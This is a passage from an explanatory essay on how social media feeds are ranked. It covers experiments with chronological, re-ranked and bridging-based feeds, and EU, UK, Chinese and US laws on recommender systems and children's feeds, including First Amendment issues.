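Another approach is to infer what users valued from their behaviour, without assuming that they valued everything they clicked. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built a model that estimates the probability that a Twitter user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it. Because value can't be observed directly, the model needs one behaviour whose meaning is clear. The researchers chose tapping "See less often", and assumed that people never do this to a notification they value.

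A rarely used button can show how often other behaviour indicates value. Suppose people tap "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of the ones they do. If they tap it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then they don't value a tenth of those, so a reply indicates value with a probability of 0.9.

People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and the model has to allow for this. When the researchers left it out, a click appeared to be a bad sign, with a 0.32 probability that the user valued the notification. When they included it, the probability rose to 0.65. For a reply, it was 0.93.

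The model also gave lingering on a tweet for more than 12 seconds a probability of 0.95, slightly above a reply. This looks doubtful, since people linger over things that appal them and may not bother to tap the button afterwards. The estimates also assume that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone. The researchers checked whether the model's inferences were plausible, but did not report whether users were any happier with notifications chosen this way.

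### Switching the ranking off

The simplest alternative is a chronological feed. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give chronological feeds to randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

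On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half and showed more posts from moderate friends, but it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge of politics did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no change in any of eight measures of attitudes.

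Facebook was changing its normal ranking while the chronological experiment ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

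The correction is large but probably doesn't reverse the result. In the experiment, the ranked feed had a 41% lower share of untrustworthy content. If the emergency measures account for a fall of 24%, the usual ranking would still have had a share about 22% lower. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures covered only part of the experiment. The finding on attitudes is harder to correct, since nobody knows how the usual ranking would have affected people that autumn.

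X offers both a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers could compare them without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, and raised engagement by 0.14 SD. The opposite switch had no comparable effect on opinions. Neither switch affected wellbeing or affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party than the other one.

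The researchers attribute the difference to whom people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after switching it off, so the activists' posts also appeared in the chronological feed. If that is right, the Meta experiment could not have detected much of ranking's effect, because its participants had already used ranked feeds for years. But the X users who began on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, had mostly chosen it over the default and may simply have been easier to influence.

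### Changing what the ranking rewards

A chronological feed removes what is good about a ranking as well as what is bad. Two experiments kept the ranking and changed what it favoured. In 2024 Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days. Participants felt warmer towards the other party when the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down the feed, and colder when it moved them up. The change was about two points on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. The Decoder reported that American polarisation usually takes about three years to change by that much.

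Stray's own experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, was much longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, chose three ranking methods through a competition among researchers and added two themselves. An extension applied them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 desktop users between September 2024 and February 2025, with 2,729 of these people keeping the platforms' own ranking as a control group. The methods were:

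- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a model judged compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved insults and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
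- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news outlets of varied politics.

Averaged over all five feeds, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between the parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 points, as people warmed to the other party and cooled slightly towards their own. Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD) reduced polarisation most, although the differences between methods were not statistically reliable. Wellbeing did not change. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on average and 0.068 SD with Add News.

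Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement" therefore fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. The increase on X also casts some doubt on the assumption that a platform's own ranking already maximises use.

Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey, though dropout rates did not differ between methods. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray argues that a platform would get larger effects than the experiment did. It could change feeds on phones, less polarised users would share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. But adaptation could also reduce the effects. Political parties responded to Facebook's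 2018 formula by becoming more negative, and publishers might learn to write posts that merely sound compassionate to a classifier.

### Approval from both sides

Diverse Approval is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The best-known working example is Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to posts. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. As Twitter's researchers described it in 2022, the system then fits this formula to all the ratings:

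predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The system infers whether people lean left or right from who agrees with whom, without using political labels. The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared leaning, and the note's helpfulness is whatever approval remains. In the published version, a note generally needed a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear.

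In a simplified example, the average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. If ninety raters on one side call a note helpful and ten on the other call it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.9. But the raters' leanings explain the whole pattern, so the note's helpfulness score is about zero and X doesn't show it. If both sides instead give a note an average rating of 0.95, leanings explain nothing, so its helpfulness score is about 0.45 and X shows it. The real calculation also shrinks the helpfulness and leaning scores towards zero, and shrinks helpfulness more, so a note needs consistent support to appear. X has since added further models and checks.

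A method that works for Community Notes may not work for a feed. Contributors to Community Notes judge whether a short correction is helpful, but most people scrolling a feed never rate anything, and it makes little sense to ask whether a post about a friend's holiday is "helpful". Some evidence from comments is encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook study that found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality.

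The Diverse Approval feed came closest to testing posts ranked by approval across a political divide, but it had no statistically significant effect on polarisation and reduced time spent on X. It also relied on a language model, not real people, to score each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 from both to qualify, and the researchers had not systematically validated the scores. The feed left non-political posts unchanged. No published experiment has ranked a whole platform's feeds by real approval across a political divide. Such a feed might also bury unpopular minority views, including correct ones.

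### Letting users choose who ranks

In all of these methods, someone other than the user picks the goal. Middleware is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for users who choose it. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it in 2020 as a way to reduce the power of large platforms without giving that power to the state. Users could choose a feed ranked by a newspaper, a church or a mental-health charity.

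Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, has worked partly in this way since 2023. Anyone can run a server that produces a feed. When a user opens the feed, the server returns an ordered list of posts, which Bluesky fetches and displays. Members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds like the ones in the experiment.

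The legal scholar Daphne Keller raised the main privacy objection in 2021. To rank someone's Facebook feed, an outside company would need to read posts that the person's friends had shared only with friends, and those friends have not agreed to that. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app that only some of them had installed. Bluesky largely avoids the problem because its posts are public, so its success is weak evidence that middleware could work on Facebook. Keller also asked how providers would make money. If they sold advertising, they would have the same reasons as the platforms to rank for engagement.

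Few people may bother to choose how their feed is ranked. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of users touch any ranking control beyond following accounts. The default has a large effect. In an internal Meta test, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. How visible the option is may matter too. In research at Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample a year later, when X offered the two feeds as tabs, 24% used the chronological one. The samples differ, so the tabs may explain only part of the gap.

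### Buttons that may not work

Users who do use a control may find it has little effect. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky. They recruited 22,722 volunteers, whose browser extension added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one type of feedback, determined by the volunteer's randomly assigned group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. The researchers then used a model trained on human judgements to check how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos, across more than 500 million recommendations.

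Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

YouTube replied that Mozilla had misunderstood how its systems work. It said the controls do not block whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable defence of a button that rejects one video, and Mozilla's measure did count similar videos that a volunteer might have been happy to see. But someone who taps "Not interested" on a war video probably wants fewer war videos, and the button carries no warning that more may appear.

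Facebook has shown that such taps can have more influence. According to documents from 2022 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as closing a post with the X in its corner, and used its predictions in ranking. Users' "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. People gave only about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, but Facebook could apply the model's predictions to everyone's feed.

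## What do laws require of ranking, and may a government set its goal?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the EU or the United States appears to require platforms to rank for wellbeing or stated preferences. Most lawmakers have asked for less, through laws that make platforms offer a second feed, change the default feed, or restrict a feature such as autoplay. One European proposal for minors comes close to prescribing the goal of ranking itself, and China's rules already do so in part.

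| Kind of rule | Enacted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an alternative | EU Digital Services Act, Article 38; China's 2022 rules | EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 |
| Change the default | New York's SAFE for Kids Act; California's SB 976 | EU KIDS Act, Article 10 |
| Restrict a feature | California's AB 1709; UK children's codes (filtering harmful posts) | EU KIDS Act, Article 9 |
| Prescribe the goal | China's 2022 rules, in part | EU KIDS Act, Article 10, in part |

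### A feed without profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch easily from the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. The European Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

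The non-profiling option required by Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act need not be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so other people's engagement still determines what appears. Article 38 does not give priority to stated preferences either. A feed that predicts each user's survey answers from their history relies on profiling, so it could not serve as the required option.

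A Dutch court has ordered Meta to make the non-profiling feed on Facebook and Instagram easy to reach and to keep it on once a user chooses it. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, had sued Meta because the apps made that feed hard to find and returned people to the profiled one when they reopened the app. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam judge, ruling in summary proceedings, called this a prohibited dark pattern, a design that steers people away from their own choices. The judge gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million if it did not. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the Commission and regulators, not national courts, should enforce the DSA. The order covered only Dutch users and left the profiled feed as the default. Since few people change ranking settings, most have probably stayed on it.

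### TikTok and the duty to reduce risks

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against those risks. These measures may include changing the recommender system.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and offered screen-time tools that were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings false and meritless and said it would challenge them by every available means.

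A second set of findings, on 6 November, concerned what the feed shows. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which TikTok recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more someone interacts with them. In a 2025 risk assessment, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok had acknowledged that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules. It said its "dispersion" models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on such themes.

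Isola objects that TikTok did not say how much repetition its models allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium partly by counting the videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Those counts do not measure whether someone is still getting repeated videos on the same theme that the rules permit.

Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them before the Commission decides. Even if the Commission confirms the November findings, TikTok could probably comply and still rank for engagement. Suppose it still scored videos by predicted engagement but copied X's rule for repeated authors, cutting the second video on a sensitive theme to 62.5% of its score. A second video about loneliness that scored 0.90 would drop to 0.56 and appear below a comedy clip at 0.60.

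### The KIDS Act would give stated preferences priority

The EU has gone further for minors. In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the DSA's duty to protect them. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, this was the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals, such as clicks and scrolling, from explicit input, such as chosen topics and survey answers. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution, also non-binding, calling for a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors. The vote was 483 to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025).

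The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before it becomes law. Article 9 would bar social media and video platforms from designing or running their services in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Article 9 lists autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting, and features that take benefits away from minors who don't return regularly.

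Article 10 would require platforms to give "priority and primary weight" to minors' stated preferences when ranking content, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. Recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals would be off by default, and platforms could not use personal data from outside the service. They would also have to evaluate their systems with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

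For minors, then, the proposal would partly set the goal of ranking, which would be stated preference. Platforms would have to measure mental health but would not have to maximise it.

The word "primary" matters because a platform could comply with a duty merely to "consider" stated preferences and change nothing that users see. In the invented example of the calm post and the insulting one, a survey weight of 0.3 would still leave the insulting post ahead, 0.48 to 0.35. A regulator could not identify the primary input just by comparing weights, because the weights depend on the scale of each prediction. The regulator would probably need to test how often stated preferences change the order of a feed.

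A bigger problem may be that platforms predict most survey answers from behaviour. If a prediction from a teenager's viewing history legally counts as an implicit signal, platforms will lose their main way of using surveys in minors' feeds. If it does not, they can still use viewing history in ranking through the model that predicts the answers.

The rules could also affect adults. Galissaire notes that the design duties would apply unless the platform had established that the user was over 18. An adult who refused an age check would apparently get the same feed as a minor.

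Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the proposal almost entirely regulates the design of services rather than their content. This lets the Commission present it as a law for the EU's internal market, whereas judging media content has traditionally been a matter for member states. Article 10 makes that distinction somewhat less clear, because it would also forbid platforms to expose minors to suggested content that becomes risky through repetition, and someone would have to decide which content that is.

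### An off switch for everyone else

The Commission's proposal for all consumers, the Digital Fairness Act, is weaker. Published on 11 November 2026, it would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

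Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone. It rejected that option partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.

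Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. Domínguez de Olazábal predicts a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tedious and the public blamed the law, and adds that an off switch should not become a defence for an otherwise unlawful design. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action wanted such features to be off unless consumers opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are seldom typical. Meta's test with like counts is better evidence that few people would use an off switch.

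The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, criticises the proposal from the other direction, arguing that there is no clinical evidence that these features are addictive. It has a point about the word "addictive", since the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but no equivalent for social media. But a law can restrict features that encourage excessive use without relying on a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues found that people would use social media much less if they had no self-control problems, and very few of those people would count as ill. Their evidence more clearly supports giving people effective limits than banning features for everyone.

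### Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates what children's feeds contain. Codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, took effect in July 2025 and cover platforms whose recommender systems could show children harmful posts. These platforms must filter out pornography and posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and make some other harmful material, such as bullying and violent content, less prominent. Larger services must also let children say they do not want to see a post. The codes do not set a goal for ranking the remaining posts. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but its first fines, in 2025, concerned age checks on pornography sites and unanswered requests for information.

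China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, or choose an option that ignores their personal characteristics, and must let them delete the interest tags the system has given them. The rules forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending. They also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to show content that fits those values prominently on home pages and trending lists. The government has thus set part of the goal of ranking, and has used that power to favour content it approves of.

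The maximum fine under these rules is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. From November 2024 to February 2025, China's internet regulator ran a campaign that required platforms to check their own algorithms for addictive effects and "information cocoons". Little public information exists on how many users switch recommendations off, or on whether the ban on inducing addiction has reduced use.

### American laws on children's feeds

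New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, bar platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both define an addictive feed as one that selects or orders posts using information associated with the user or their device, with exemptions including posts from accounts the user follows. Neither definition depends on whether the feed makes people spend longer on the app. A feed that ranked posts by a teenager's predicted survey answers would therefore appear to count as addictive, even if it led them to use the app less. These laws make it harder to personalise a minor's feed for any purpose, including better ones than engagement.

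The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that studies data policy, warns that less personalised feeds may amplify spam and misinformation and make it harder to keep age-inappropriate posts away from minors. The Meta election experiment gives this warning some support, because its chronological feed showed more content from untrustworthy sources.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes its rules. She published a draft of them in September 2025. California's law has been in litigation for most of its existence. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop it. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of it. The judges held that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf, because whether a feed counts as expression depends on how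 each company's algorithm works. But they blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

The companies then brought their own cases. In August 2026 Meta told a court that without quick relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied to such objections in October by telling the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are habit-forming, addictive and harmful to children.

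By early November TikTok had lost the initial ruling in its case. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) reports that teenagers' feeds in California now default to one hour a day unless a parent unlocks them. TikTok already had a 60-minute default for under-18s, so requiring parental consent for a personalised feed is probably the bigger change. The Ninth Circuit could still reverse the ruling.

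In September 2026, California went beyond consent and banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*. The law, AB 1709, penalises platforms up to $50,000 per child, and only the state can enforce it, according to Rijo (2026) in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*. Google, Meta and TikTok have challenged this law too.

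Lawsuits over past conduct also pressure platforms. Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over claims that it knowingly hooked children on Facebook and Instagram. Parsons (2026), in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, notes that the settlement's youth safety requirements resemble measures that about half of the states have already enacted.

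### Is a ranked feed speech?

The US First Amendment protects authors and also editors who choose what to publish. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court indicated that a feed which applies a company's own content standards is protected expression, and that a state may not interfere with it to correct the balance of views. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the answer might be different for an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

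The gap in *Moody* is awkward for platforms, which publicly defend engagement as a record of what users want. If a company tells a court that its feed merely follows users' behaviour, it weakens its claim that the feed expresses the company's own judgement. Few real feeds follow behaviour alone, though. X chose to subtract points for predicted reports, and Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. Judges will have to decide whether such choices protect the whole feed, or whether a state may regulate the part that responds only to behaviour.

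A platform whose recommendations are protected as its own speech can also lose immunity from lawsuits over them. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge". The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, so TikTok could not rely on Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

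Legal scholars disagreed about automated selection long before *Moody*. In a 2012 paper commissioned by Google, Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk argued that search results are protected speech because they reflect engineers' judgements about what is useful. Tim Wu answered in *Machine Speech* (2013) that courts should not protect software that mainly performs a function for its users. Social feeds fall between these positions, because engineers choose the formula's weights but most of its inputs come from users' behaviour.

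In *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology* (2019), Kyle Langvardt was unsure how many limits on features such as streaks and notification badges courts would uphold, but he argued that well-drafted limits would restrict companies' expression very little and might improve online discussion by reducing distraction. Calvert, in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (2026), wants the courts to block AB 1709. A ban on personalised feeds does go much further than the limits Langvardt discussed, because it affects which posts people find as well as how the app prompts them.

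### Would a wellbeing mandate favour some content?

If a court treats a feed as speech, a law regulating it is much more likely to survive if it doesn't single out particular content. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that do, which means the state must prove a compelling interest and show that the law is narrowly tailored to it. A content-neutral law need only serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on autoplay has a good claim to be neutral because it applies regardless of what a video contains. Daphne Keller argued in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that a law against amplifying particular kinds of lawful speech faces much the same obstacles as a law against the speech itself.

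A wellbeing mandate could look neutral and still favour some content. If a platform finds that posts about a war make readers more anxious and posts about cooking do not, a law requiring it to rank for lower anxiety would push the war posts down the feed, even if the statute never mentions war. The Supreme Court held in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) that listeners' reactions to speech are not a content-neutral basis for regulating it. A requirement to rank posts by how they make readers feel therefore seems not to be content-neutral.

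A legislature could avoid scoring individual posts by requiring platforms to compare whole ranking formulas in long experiments and keep the one whose users report better lives. That would be more neutral, but the evidence might be too weak to justify the requirement. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the supporting studies showed only correlations and small effects. The effects of ranking on wellbeing are usually small too. European courts ask whether a restriction on expression is necessary and proportionate, without the American presumption against content-based laws, so a mandate that failed in the United States might survive in the EU.

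A law based on stated preferences would be easier to defend, because each user would decide what to see less of. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. It mattered that the householder, not the government, made that judgement. A law requiring "not interested" buttons to work could rely on the same reasoning. But a duty to rank the whole feed by stated preference would be closer to making a magazine order its pages by reader survey, and *Rowan*, which concerned a right to refuse mail, did not allow the government to do that.
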